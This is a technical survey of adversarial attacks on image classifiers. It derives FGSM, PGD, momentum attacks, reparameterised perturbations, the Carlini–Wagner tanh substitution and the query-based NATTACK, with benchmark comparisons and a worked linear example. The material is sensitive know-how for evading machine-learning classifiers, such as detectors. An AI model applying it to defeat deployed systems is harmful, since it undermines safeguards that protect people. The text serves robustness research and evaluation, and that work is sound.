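# Non-linear and reparameterised adversarial attacks on image classifiers

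## Linear gradient attacks and what changes when a perturbation is built from parameters

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, while a person still sees the original content. In attacks on image classifiers, the perturbation is the difference between the altered image and the original, often a faint pattern of noise. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies these attacks as "evasion", meaning that the attacker alters the model's input but not the trained model. Biggio and colleagues and Szegedy and colleagues independently showed in 2013 that an attacker can find such inputs using gradients, which measure how the model's output responds to a small change in each pixel. Most attacks on image classifiers still use gradients and add a separate small change to every pixel.

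In a smaller family of attacks, called reparameterised attacks, the attacker writes the perturbation, or the whole altered image, as the output of a function with adjustable parameters and then tunes those parameters. The function is usually non-linear and might be a colour curve, a warp or an image generator. Whether this approach helps the attacker depends on how it compares with the baseline, which is the fast gradient sign method and its descendants.

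### Budgets, access and two ways of counting success

An attacker's budget, ε, is the largest change they may make to an image. It is usually measured with the L-infinity norm, which means that no colour value of any pixel may change by more than ε. The L2 norm instead limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot if they change the rest very little. Digital images usually store 256 levels per colour, so papers give ε either in levels or as a fraction of 255.

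Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justified a small budget by the precision of the data, arguing that a classifier has no good reason to respond to changes finer than the sensor records. That argument covers a change of about one level, but common budgets are much larger. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review and benchmark, use 16/255, about 6% of the full range. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, stopped at 16 levels on the grounds that people see such a perturbation as slight noise, if they see it at all. ε is therefore a proxy for visibility, and its accuracy as a proxy matters a great deal once perturbations have structure.

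A white-box attacker has the model's weights and gradients. NIST uses the term more broadly, to include knowledge of the training data. A black-box attacker has neither weights nor gradients, and can either send the model many queries or rely on transfer, which means building the adversarial example on an available source model and then trying it on the target model.

Two common measures of transfer can rank attacks differently. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines the transfer rate as the share of examples fooling the source model that also fool the target. Wang and colleagues instead report the success rate, which is the share of all altered images that the target gets wrong. Suppose one attack fools the source on 400 images out of 1,000, and 240 of those also fool the target, while another fools the source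 on all 1,000 and the target on 360. The first has the better transfer rate, 60% against 36%, but an attacker who wants to fool the target would probably pick the second.

Success rates can include images that the model would have misclassified without an attack. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, the three basic attacks described below score 40.0%, 39.7% and 40.6% against a model hardened by adversarial training (training on adversarial examples with their correct labels). Because the scores of these attacks differ widely elsewhere, such similar figures probably reflect the hardened model's ordinary error rate more than the effect of the attacks.

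### The sign step

Let $L(x)$ be the classifier's loss on image $x$ with its true label, a number that grows as the model becomes more wrong. For a small perturbation $d$, the loss is approximately linear:

$$L(x+d) \approx L(x) + \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\, d_i .$$

The attacker wants the sum as large as possible with every $|d_i| \le \varepsilon$. No pixel's term depends on any other pixel, so the attacker can maximise each one alone: move the pixel up by the full ε if its derivative is positive, and down by the full ε if it is negative. That is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM:

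$$d = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(x)).$$

The predicted rise in loss is ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives, and no other perturbation within the budget can raise the loss more, as long as the linear approximation holds. The perturbation uses only the sign of the gradient because the budget is set in the L∞ norm. Under an L2 budget, the same argument gives $d = \varepsilon \nabla L / \lVert \nabla L \rVert_2$, which makes larger changes where the gradient is larger.

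The sum also explains why tiny changes to each pixel can have a large effect on the output. If a linear model has $n$ inputs and its weights have average magnitude $m$, the sign step moves its output by $\varepsilon m n$. With a fixed budget per pixel, the effect therefore grows with the number of input values, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. For logistic regression, which is linear up to its final squashing function, FGSM finds the exact worst-case perturbation within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate, and the sign step at ε = 0.25 (on a scale of 0 to 1) raised the error to 99%. At the same ε, a maxout network, which is a small non-linear network, had an error of 89.4% on the ten-digit task.

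### Repeating the step

The gradient at the original image says less and less as the image moves away from it. Kurakin and colleagues therefore took many small steps and recalculated the gradient after each:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\{\, x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(x_t)) \,\}.$$

Clipping moves any value that is more than ε from the original, or outside the valid pixel range, to the nearest limit. The iterative attack was introduced as the basic iterative method (BIM) and is now usually called I-FGSM. Its original step size α was one level out of 255, with 20 steps at ε = 16. Other versions fix the number of steps $T$ and set α = ε/T, so the steps cannot add up to more than ε.

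The single-step attack halved Inception v3's accuracy on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images even at the smallest values of ε. Accuracy then stayed roughly level up to ε = 32 and approached zero only near ε = 128, where people could no longer recognise the images either. The iterated attack reduced accuracy more than the single-step attack at every ε below 48.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same procedure as I-FGSM. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) wrote the clipping as a projection back onto the set of allowed perturbations, and restarted the search from random points inside the budget. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer* (2020) records the usual convention that I-FGSM becomes PGD when the search begins at a random point. Restarts help check whether a single run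 got stuck. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 starting points for each of five images. The runs ended at many points that were far apart but had very similar losses.

The momentum version, MI-FGSM, carries a running total of past gradients. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, update it as

$$m_{t+1} = \mu\, m_t + \frac{\nabla L(x_t)}{\lVert \nabla L(x_t) \rVert_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(m_{t+1}),$$

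where μ sets how slowly old gradients fade. With μ = 0 the method reduces to I-FGSM. They divide by the summed absolute gradient because its scale varies a lot from one step to the next, and without the division a single large gradient could dominate the total.

The table gives success rates in per cent from two experiments nine years apart. The first three columns come from Dong and colleagues, who built their examples on Inception v3. The last three come from Wang and colleagues, who used ResNet-50 as the source and included a vision transformer (ViT), which is designed quite differently from the convolutional networks in the other columns.

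| Attack | Inception v3 (source, 2017) | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 | ResNet-50 (source, 2026) | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3 | 28.2 | 25.3 | 49.2 | 54.6 | 11.9 |
| I-FGSM | 100.0 | 22.8 | 16.2 | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0 | 48.8 | 35.6 | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 |

In both experiments, iteration brings success on the source model to nearly 100% but lowers success on the other models below that of the single step. Adding momentum raises it above the single step's. Dong and colleagues attribute this pattern to the single step underfitting the source model and plain iteration overfitting it. Oddly, in the 2026 figures, FGSM fooled VGG-16 more often than it fooled the source model. At least 5.4% of the images must therefore have fooled VGG-16 but not the source, and a transfer rate defined as Q/P would leave them out.

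Momentum is no longer a strong baseline for transfer. In the 2026 benchmark, it averaged 38.3% across thirteen models and defences, including the source model, while the best gradient-based method averaged 77.5%. Transferring better than I-FGSM is also a low standard for a new attack.

### What is linear about a linear attack

These attacks are called linear because the attacker chooses each step by treating the loss as a linear function of the pixels near the current image. The classifier and the sign function are both non-linear. After ten steps, the perturbation is a clipped sum of ten sign patterns, each computed at a different point, and it need not resemble the first gradient. Mądry and colleagues found adversarial perturbations that had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image, which would have lowered the loss on a linear model.

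Goodfellow and colleagues also claimed that networks are too linear to resist such steps. This hypothesis about classifiers needs separate tests. An attacker can use a linear approximation at each step without believing the hypothesis.

### Moving the parameters instead of the pixels

Now let the attacker write the perturbation as $d = g(\theta)$, where θ is a list of $k$ parameters and $d$ has $n$ pixel values. The Jacobian $J$ is the $n \times k$ table of derivatives $\partial d_i / \partial \theta_j$, and its column $j$ is the pattern that appears in the image when parameter $j$ moves slightly. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters is $J^\top \nabla L$. A gradient step of size η therefore changes θ by $\eta J^\top \nabla L$, and that change in θ moves the perturbation by about

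$$\Delta d \approx \eta\, J J^\top \nabla L .$$

*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) derives the same expression for model training, with a minus sign because training lowers the loss. The expression is exact in the paper's setting of infinitely small steps.

A gradient step taken directly on the pixels changes the perturbation by $\eta \nabla L$. A small step on the parameters instead changes it by approximately $\eta J J^\top \nabla L$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the function that maps the parameters to the perturbation. To first order, this step cannot lower the loss, since the predicted gain is $\eta \lVert J^\top \nabla L \rVert^2$. The gain can be zero even where the pixel gradient is large. The search then stalls because, to first order, no change to the parameters raises the loss.

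When every pixel has its own parameter, $J J^\top$ is diagonal and only reweights the gradient. In an example from Li and colleagues, each output is the square of its parameter, so the weights are four times the current outputs and large values change faster than small ones. The square would be a bad perturbation function because it can only brighten pixels, and a search that began at zero would never leave zero. Such reweighting has long been used in optimisation, where it is called preconditioning. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* explains that, for images, multiplying the gradient by a suitable matrix amounts to optimising a different parameterisation of the same input. The loss usually has many local optima, and the weights affect which one the search finds.

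With fewer parameters than pixels, the function also limits the directions in which the perturbation can move. $J J^\top$ has rank at most $k$, so with ten parameters every small step is a mixture of ten patterns, and the gradient's components in the other 150,518 dimensions have no effect. If $g$ is linear, these patterns are fixed, so the perturbation stays in a ten-dimensional subspace. A non-linear $g$ makes the patterns change with θ, and the perturbation moves on a curved surface that still has only ten dimensions.

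A reparameterised attack still uses only gradients with respect to the input, which it passes through $J$. Mądry and colleagues conjectured in 2017, from experiments on small images, that no attack using only these gradients would find much better optima than PGD within the same budget. If the conjecture is right, a reparameterised attack with white-box access and the same pixel budget should at best roughly match a well-run PGD. Any real advantage would have to come from a different budget, changes that people notice less, or transfer.

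### A worked example with three pixels

Suppose a model's score is $w \cdot x$ with weights $w = (1, -2, 0.5)$, and an attacker wants to raise the score by changing each input value by at most ε = 0.1. FGSM gives the perturbation $d = (0.1, -0.1, 0.1)$, which raises the score by 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.35, the largest increase possible within that limit.

If the attacker can only change brightness uniformly, all three pixels share one parameter. $J$ is then a column of ones, and $J J^\top w$ replaces each weight with the sum of the weights, −0.5. The attacker must therefore darken the image to raise the score, even though darkening the first and third pixels lowers it. Darkening by the full budget of 0.1 contributes −0.1, +0.2 and −0.05, a net gain of 0.05. Matching FGSM would require darkening by 0.7, seven times the budget, which would ruin almost any image whose pixel values run from 0 to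 1.

The factor of seven is the sum of the absolute weights, 3.5, divided by the absolute value of their sum, 0.5. It depends entirely on how well the permitted pattern fits the weights. If the second weight had been +2, uniform brightening would have been the FGSM perturbation. Adding a second parameter also helps. If the first pixel moves freely and the other two move together, the gain at ε = 0.1 is 0.25. With many pixels and weights of equal size but random sign, the factor for uniform brightening would be around the square root of the number of values, or nearly 400 for a 224-by-224 colour image. Real gradients are not random, and an attacker picks a function in the hope that its patterns fit them better than chance.

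Deep networks show a similar trade. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, confined PGD to random subspaces of the input, drawing a new one for each image. Success rose with the quantity

$$\varepsilon \left( \frac{\dim V}{\dim X} \right)^{1/q}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1,$$

where $V$ is the permitted subspace, $X$ the full input space and $p$ the norm of the budget (for $p$ above 1). For L-infinity budgets $q$ is 1, so an attacker who can alter a tenth of the values needs ten times the ε for the same success. For L2 budgets the factor is only the square root of ten, about 3.2. They tested this on 10,000 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50, and the curves for different subspace sizes nearly coincided after rescaling.

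The formula follows from the linear model because an attacker who can change only $k$ of $n$ values gains from $k$ weights instead of $n$. Ordinary budgets are larger than an attack on all $n$ values needs, and success fell sharply only when the permitted share dropped below about 10%. For ten random values out of 150,528, the formula would require a budget some 15,000 times larger, which no image could accommodate. Attacks with ten parameters or fewer exist, so their patterns must fit the gradient far better than random ones. Godfrey and colleagues also stress that particular subspaces can do much better than random ones.

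Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, tried to separate the effect of the number of parameters on attack strength from the effect of non-linearity. They generated 10-by-10 images around ten handwritten digits, trained a two-layer network to tell 0–4 from 5–9, and attacked it with functions of $k$ parameters. Attacks grew stronger as $k$ increased. Passing the altered image through a rectifier, which sets negative values to zero, made attacks weaker. Adding a pattern to the image worked better than rescaling the image's own components. They concluded that more non-linearity gives weaker attacks, and called this surprising.

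The $J J^\top$ expression helps explain the rectifier result. Wherever the rectifier outputs zero, the matching row of $J$ is also zero, so the attacker loses control of that pixel. The rescaling comparison is weak evidence about non-linearity, because for a given image the paper's rescaling function is linear in its parameters. The function also discards everything in the image outside the chosen $k$ patterns, so the comparison changes far more than the function's shape. The paper's theoretical bound, for a linear classifier under additive attacks, fits the three-pixel example better. Under this bound, the attacker can reduce the classifier's margin by at most an amount proportional to ε, to $k$, and to how well the best-fitting pattern lines up with the weights.

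### Bounding, shaping and generating

The non-linear functions in these attacks do three quite different jobs, and an argument for one of them seldom carries over to another.

Some functions only bound the perturbation. If $d_i = \varepsilon \tanh(\theta_i)$, every pixel keeps its own parameter and no value of θ can exceed the budget, so the attacker needs no clipping. $J J^\top$ is diagonal, and each diagonal entry shrinks as its pixel's change nears the limit. Because every perturbation strictly inside the budget remains available, such a function can help or hinder the search, but it cannot make the perturbation smoother or more natural.

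Functions that shape the change across the whole image, such as smooth waves, procedural textures, warps or a single colour mapping, tie pixels together. This restricts the directions in which the attacker can change the image, so the attack usually needs a larger ε. The larger ε is worthwhile only if people notice the structured change less than noise of the same size, as they might with a shift in lighting, and the L-infinity norm does not measure that difference. *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (2018) instead limits how far the physical parameters of a scene may move, using a renderer that can differentiate pixel colours with respect to those parameters. Attackers outside the laboratory seem unconcerned with pixel budgets anyway. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which 100 real adversarial images relied on cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of gradient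 optimisation.

When a function generates the whole image, $d$ is the difference between its output and the original, including any error the generator makes in reproducing the original. Pixel budgets can then become so large that comparisons at "equal ε" are misleading. Joshi and colleagues altered attributes such as apparent age in photographs of faces, measured the largest pixel change this caused, and used it as the budget for the pixel attacks. Their attack with several attributes cut a gender classifier's accuracy to 1%, compared with 26.2% for PGD and 0% for the Carlini–Wagner attack, another pixel-based method. But every face they generated was within PGD's budget, so a perfect pixel search could have found the same faces. PGD's weaker result is therefore a failure of its search, and is no evidence that the generator found adversarial examples that pixel attacks cannot reach.

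## The tanh change of variables: the Carlini–Wagner attack

The Carlini–Wagner attack of 2016 is the best-known attack that uses a non-linear function, the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), only to keep pixel values in range. It clearly beat PGD in the face experiment of Joshi and colleagues. The tanh is its most recognisable feature, but the attack also differs from PGD in its loss, optimiser and treatment of distance, so the tanh may contribute little to its success.

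### Distance plus a weighted loss

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, studied targeted attacks, in which the attacker picks a wrong class $t$ and succeeds only if the model outputs that class. The attacker wants the smallest perturbation $d$ that achieves this while every value of $x+d$ stays between 0 and 1. Gradient methods cannot use the condition "the model outputs $t$" directly, because the predicted class jumps from one label to another. Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a function $f$ that is zero or less when the model outputs $t$, and minimised

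$$\lVert d \rVert_2^2 + c\, f(x+d), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big).$$

Here $Z_i$ is the logit of class $i$, the raw score that the network's last step (the softmax) turns into a probability. If the target's logit is 3 and the highest other logit is 7, $f$ is 4 and the search tries to lower it. With κ = 0, $f$ stops falling once the target draws level, and only the distance term then affects the search, pulling the image back until the target barely wins. With κ = 5, the search continues until the target leads by 5. κ is therefore called the confidence margin, and it strongly affects transfer.

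Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of $f$, and the best found perturbations about a third the size of those found by the worst. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, did badly because its gradient grows from about $2^{-20}$ at the original image to about $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial example. A weight $c$ large enough to start the search is then far too large once the image has moved, and the distance term barely affects the search. The target's logit changes almost linearly between the two images, so a loss based on logits can use a single $c$ for the whole search.

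The maximum in $f$ has a weakness: its gradient follows only one competing class at a time. *Tropical Bisectors and Carlini-Wagner Attacks* (2025), which still uses the tanh objective, examines networks with a layer built on max-plus ("tropical") arithmetic. On these networks, a step that lowers the term for one class can let the term for an ignored class rise again, and the paper proposes a modified attack to address this.

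The attacker uses binary search to find the smallest $c$ for which the attack succeeds. On handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), values below 0.1 rarely worked, while values above 1 always worked but gave larger perturbations. In 70% of cases, the smallest successful $c$ gave a distance within 5% of the best found. When comparing loss functions, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of this search with 10,000 steps each, or 200,000 gradient calculations per image, compared with about ten for a typical I-FGSM run.

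### Tanh against projection and clipping

There are several ways to keep pixels valid during such a search. Projected descent takes a step and then clips the image, which interferes with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Clipped descent leaves the variables free and puts the clipping inside the loss. A variable that strays far outside the range then has a gradient of exactly zero, and the search has no way of telling that it should come back. The change of variables replaces $d$ with a new unknown $w$:

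$$d_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w_i) + 1\big) - x_i .$$

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, $x_i + d_i$ always lies between 0 and 1, and any ordinary optimiser can adjust $w$ freely. Carlini and Wagner used Adam, which divides each variable's step by the recent size of its gradient. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good solutions, but more slowly.

Carlini and Wagner tested every combination of loss and method on 1,000 random cases. The table shows some of the MNIST results for randomly chosen target classes. Each entry gives the mean L2 distance over successful attacks, with the success rate in brackets.

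| Loss | Tanh | Projected | Clipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin (the one adopted) | 3.47 (100%) | 3.41 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) |
| Cross-entropy | 4.35 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) | 5.21 (100%) |
| Margin between probabilities | 3.22 (44%) | 15.06 (74%) | 8.99 (63%) |

With the adopted loss, tanh beat clipping by about 16% and was level with projection or very slightly behind it. When the loss was the margin between probabilities, tanh failed more often than either alternative. The mean distance in that row leaves out the hard images on which tanh failed, so its low value is not an advantage.

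*EAD* (2017) provides a second comparison, minimising the same objective with an optional penalty on the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. Without the penalty, both the tanh version and a projected method succeeded every time on MNIST, with mean L2 distances of 1.972 and 1.953 respectively. With an L1 penalty of 0.01, the projected method cut the total absolute change from 22.6 to 13.6, while the tanh version cut it only from 22.5 to 22.3. An L1 penalty works by setting many changes to exactly zero. The projected method has an explicit step that does this, and the tanh version does not.

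These results fit Mądry and colleagues' conjecture that other gradient attacks would not find much better optima than PGD. For L2 distance, tanh is a convenient way to keep pixels valid, and projection works equally well.

### FGSM and defensive distillation

The attack has versions for several norms. The L-infinity version is the natural one to compare with FGSM, but it needed a further change. Penalising the largest change directly affects only one pixel at a time, so the search alternates between pixels without making progress. Carlini and Wagner instead penalised every change above a threshold, and lowered the threshold by 10% whenever all changes fell below it. The next table shows the mean L-infinity distance needed to reach a random target class, on a scale of 0 to 1, with success rates in brackets.

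| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet (Inception v3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, L-infinity | 0.16 (100%) | 0.013 (100%) | 0.006 (100%) |
| I-FGSM | 0.19 (100%) | 0.014 (100%) | 0.01 (99%) |
| FGSM | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |

FGSM does far worse than the Carlini–Wagner attack, but it takes only a single step, which is a poor way to reach a chosen class among 1,000. I-FGSM comes close on the two smaller datasets. For the easiest target class on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), I-FGSM needed a smaller average change, 0.0078 against 0.0092, although the paper's abstract describes the new attacks as never worse. I-FGSM was also about ten times faster. The Carlini–Wagner attack's clearest gain is on ImageNet, where its average change of 0.006 is about one and a half levels out of 255. Rounding to whole levels can undo an attack that small, so Carlini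 and Wagner rounded every image before checking whether the attack had succeeded.

The attack became famous for breaking defensive distillation. The defender trains a network with its logits divided by a temperature such as 100, uses its output probabilities as labels to train a second network in the same way, and then runs the second network without the division. This had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from about 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner found that the logits had grown roughly a hundredfold. The softmax then gave probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient rounded to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and the earlier attacks failed because they relied on that gradient.

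Carlini and Wagner's own attack succeeded on every image, with the mean L2 distance on MNIST rising only from 1.76 to 2.2. An older attack using L-BFGS, an optimiser that handles pixel limits without any change of variables, also stopped failing once they gave it the logit loss, so the tanh was not what broke the defence. FGSM was an exception. Dividing the logits by the temperature restored its gradients, but the attack still failed, and they could not explain why.

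The Carlini–Wagner attack has another advantage, unrelated to the tanh. It can start far from the original image because it treats distance only as a penalty, whereas PGD must start inside its budget. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, used label smoothing, which means training on softened labels, to train a CIFAR-10 model that kept about 75% accuracy under PGD. The Carlini–Wagner attack reduced accuracy to 37.8% when it started from the original image, and to 8.5% when it started from a black one. Many defence papers report a "CW" attack that is actually PGD with the margin loss, and that version left this model with 74.1% accuracy. The Carlini–Wagner and PGD budgets use different norms, so their figures are only roughly comparable, but the effect of the starting point is clear.

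### Keeping the change within ε as well

The 2016 substitution guarantees a valid image but sets no limit on the change. Later versions fit the tanh to the range that each pixel may actually use:

$$l = \max(x-\varepsilon, 0), \quad u = \min(x+\varepsilon, 1), \quad x' = l + \frac{u-l}{2}\big(\tanh(w)+1\big).$$

The documentation of a software library, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), already describes an L-infinity version that, unlike the original, guarantees the ε limit. Fu and colleagues presented the formula above as a new attack combining the substitution with PGD's objective. Liu and Lyu used an equivalent formula in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Local Mixup* (2024).

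With ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, a pixel can change by at most 0.031 in either direction. A bright pixel with $x = 0.98$ cannot exceed 1, so its usable range is −0.031 to +0.020. Setting $w = 0$ puts the pixel in the middle of that range, a change of about −0.006. Starting at the original value requires $w \approx 0.23$. For a pixel at least ε from both 0 and 1, the range is symmetric and $w = 0$ leaves the pixel unchanged.

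At $w = 2$ the pixel has changed by +0.019 and is less than 0.001 from its limit. The slope of tanh, $1 - \tanh^2(w)$, has fallen to about 7% of its value at $w = 0$. This saturation shrinks the gradient with respect to $w$ by the same factor. In plain gradient descent the slope enters twice, as in the $J J^\top$ expression, once in the gradient and once when the change in $w$ becomes a change in the pixel. The same gradient in the image therefore moves this pixel only 0.5% as far as it would at $w = 0$.

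Saturation does no harm to a pixel that belongs at its limit, as every pixel does when the model is linear, but it slows the search when a pixel has to move back. If the gradient in the image stays constant and the steps are small, bringing a pixel from $w = 3$ to $w = -3$ takes about 17 times as many steps as it would if the slope of tanh stayed at its maximum. In PGD, a pixel at its limit moves by a full step as soon as the sign of its gradient flips. Tanh, which Carlini and Wagner presented as a smoothed form of clipping that avoids flat spots, replaces a gradient of zero with one that may be very small.

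### Pixels that start at exactly 0 or 1

In the 2016 version, a pixel of exactly 0 or 1 corresponds to an infinite $w$. Carlini and Wagner scaled the tanh by slightly more than a half to avoid dividing by zero. This makes the starting value finite but leaves it where the tanh is nearly flat. For example, a white pixel placed half a millionth below 1 has $w \approx 7.25$, where the slope of the tanh is two millionths of its maximum.

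The attack succeeded on every MNIST image tested, even though most of each image is black background. Adam probably explains a good part of this. It divides by the recent gradient size, so a tiny but consistent gradient still produces a step of roughly the learning rate. At a rate of 0.01, the pixel's variable would need about 500 steps to get from 7.25 back to 2. That fits in a run of 1,000 or 10,000 steps, but not in the ten steps typical of transfer attacks.

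Some implementations do not work around the loss of these pixels. In *Federated Zeroth-Order Optimization with Direction Aggregation and Variance Reduction* (2026), the attack converts each image to tanh space, adds one perturbation shared by all images of a class, and converts back. Pixel values at either end of the range stay fixed whatever the perturbation is, and the attacker has only weak control over values nearby.

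The L-infinity version largely avoids the problem. A white pixel may move between 1 − ε and 1, so at $w = 0$ it has half the slope of a mid-grey pixel, which is enough for the attack to change it. But it starts ε/2 too dark, which is four levels on the 0–255 scale when ε is 8/255. Fu and colleagues started every pixel at $w = 0$ and accepted this shift. Liu and Lyu drew each starting $w$ from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so about a third of mid-range pixels begin with more than three-quarters of their budget used.

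### Tanh, sigmoid and arctan

Any smooth function with a limited range could replace the tanh. Wang, Li and colleagues (2019) also considered the sigmoid and arctan for *Daedalus*, an attack that floods object detectors with false detections. They chose tanh because its gradients are generally larger, which should make the attack converge faster. Tanh does have larger gradients near the middle of the range. The table compares the three functions, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

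| Function | Slope at $w=0$ | Slope at $w=3$ | $w$ at 98.2% of the range | Slope there, relative to $w=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(\tanh w + 1)/2$ | 0.50 | 0.005 | 2 | 7% |
| Sigmoid | 0.25 | 0.045 | 4 | 7% |
| $1/2 + \arctan(w)/\pi$ | 0.32 | 0.032 | 17.7 | 0.3% |

The sigmoid is the rescaled tanh with $w$ halved, so choosing between them is equivalent to choosing a step size. Beyond $w \approx 1.06$ the sigmoid is the steeper of the two. Arctan is a different function, and it approaches its limits much more slowly. It is steeper than tanh at a given large $w$, but this doesn't make it safer from saturation. When both functions have brought a pixel equally close to a limit, arctan's slope is far smaller than tanh's, relative to each function's slope at the middle of its range. For an attack meant to push most pixels near their limits, there is therefore a better reason to prefer tanh over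 arctan than over the sigmoid.

### NATTACK: learning a distribution without gradients

The change of variables also helps an attacker who can only query the model. *ZOO* (2017), an early attack of this kind, kept the Carlini–Wagner objective but replaced logits with log-probabilities. It estimated each derivative by nudging one pixel value up and down and comparing the outputs. A full gradient for a 64-by-64 colour image takes 24,576 queries, so the attack updated small batches of pixels instead.

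Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *NATTACK*, stopped looking for a single adversarial image and learned a probability distribution from which most samples are adversarial. The distribution is a normal one over the inputs to the tanh, with a mean μ for each input and a fixed spread σ. In each round the attacker does the following:

1. Draw $b$ samples $z_j = \mu + \sigma e_j$, where $e_j$ is standard normal noise.
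2. Turn each sample into an image with $(\tanh(z_j)+1)/2$, and clip its difference from the original to the budget.
3. Query the model on each image and calculate the loss $f_j$, which is low when the attack is close to success.
4. Standardise the losses to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, giving $\hat f_j$, and update the mean:

$$\mu \leftarrow \mu - \frac{\eta}{b\sigma}\sum_{j=1}^{b} \hat f_j\, e_j .$$

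Noise that led to a low loss has a negative $\hat f_j$, so the mean moves towards it, and the mean moves away from noise that led to a high loss. On average, these updates follow the gradient of the expected loss with respect to μ, without the attacker differentiating the model. The attack therefore works even where a defence makes the model's gradients useless. The standard setting uses 300 samples per round for up to 600 rounds, or up to 180,000 queries per image. For ImageNet, the attacker learns a 32-by-32 pattern and enlarges it, which cuts the number of means to 3,072.

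NATTACK succeeded on every image against six of thirteen defences, and on more than 90% of images against five others. Its success rate was lowest against adversarial training, at 47.9%. This was close to the 46.9% achieved by BPDA, a white-box attack that approximates gradients where a defence hides them.

The paper also measured the effect of the change of variables on its own, which is rare. Li, Li and colleagues started with an older query attack that estimates the pixel gradient and takes projected sign steps. It succeeded 42.3% of the time against a defence that combines adversarial training with a recoding of pixel values. Moving the projection inside the loss raised the success rate to 54.7%, then adding the tanh raised it to 83.3%, and standardising the losses raised it to 90.9%. Against a second defence, which randomly drops parts of the network's activity, the tanh raised success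 only from 97.7% to 98.9%, but there was little room for improvement.

Tanh can help a search considerably when gradients are unavailable, possibly because of how far the samples move each pixel. With σ = 0.1, a mid-grey pixel varies with a standard deviation of about 0.05, more than the 0.031 budget used in most of the tests. If the mean starts at the original image, clipping moves over half of these pixel values to the limits of the budget. The search then compares images that use the whole budget, like those the sign step produces.

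### Does the tanh help transfer?

The confidence margin κ clearly affects how well the original attack transfers. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST models on separate halves of the training data and attacked one of them with κ between 0 and 40, keeping the tanh the same throughout. Transfer to the other model rose steadily up to κ = 20 and then levelled off near 100%. Transfer to a distilled model reached 100% at κ = 40. This makes sense because at κ = 0 the attack stops just across the source model's boundary, and another model's boundary will usually be in a slightly different place. A larger margin also needs a larger perturbation, which accounts for part of the gain. Papers that use the κ = 0 attack as a transfer baseline are testing a setting that Carlini and Wagner recommended only for attacking a model directly.

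The full Carlini–Wagner attack shows no sign of transferring better than PGD. Fu and colleagues built examples on a normally trained network and tested them on the label-smoothed one. Its accuracy fell to 8.2% under PGD and 9.2% under Carlini–Wagner, while two adversarially trained models kept 85% or more against both. NATTACK's examples transferred less well than BPDA's, which NATTACK's designers attributed to BPDA's access to gradients.

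Liu and Lyu report much better transfer with the L-infinity tanh, but their attack combines it with random image transformations, mixing of image regions, an adaptive optimiser and an extra loss term that pushes the image away from its true class. With ResNet-50 as the source, the attack fooled DenseNet-121 on 90.8% of images, compared with 76.6% for the best earlier attack they tested. In a separate run without the extra loss term, it fooled DenseNet-121 on 78.7%. Most of the lead therefore came from that term, much as the original attack's transfer came from κ.

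The optimiser has a smaller effect on this kind of success. In tanh space, momentum and the adaptive method fooled DenseNet-121 equally often, about 90% of the time, though the adaptive method reached the chosen target class more often, 45.2% against 39.0%. (*Making Adversarial Examples More Transferable and Indistinguishable*, a 2020 paper that applies tanh to the gradient instead of the variable, likewise credits Adam with better transfer and the tanh mainly with smaller perturbations.)

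Liu and Lyu also varied the two settings that control how much past gradients affect the optimiser's update. With both at zero, the update reduces to the sign of the current gradient, so the attack becomes I-FGSM on $w$. This version reached the target class 62.4% of the time on DenseNet-121, compared with 44.3% for the default adaptive settings. Its step size was 1.0, and one such step from $w = 0$ moves a mid-range pixel by 76% of its budget, whereas the competing attacks moved each pixel by only 10% of the budget per step. Larger steps might therefore explain some of the improvement. Running the same attack without the tanh and with equally large pixel steps would test this, but none of the paper's comparisons removes the tanh.

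## Replacing the sign function in iterative attacks

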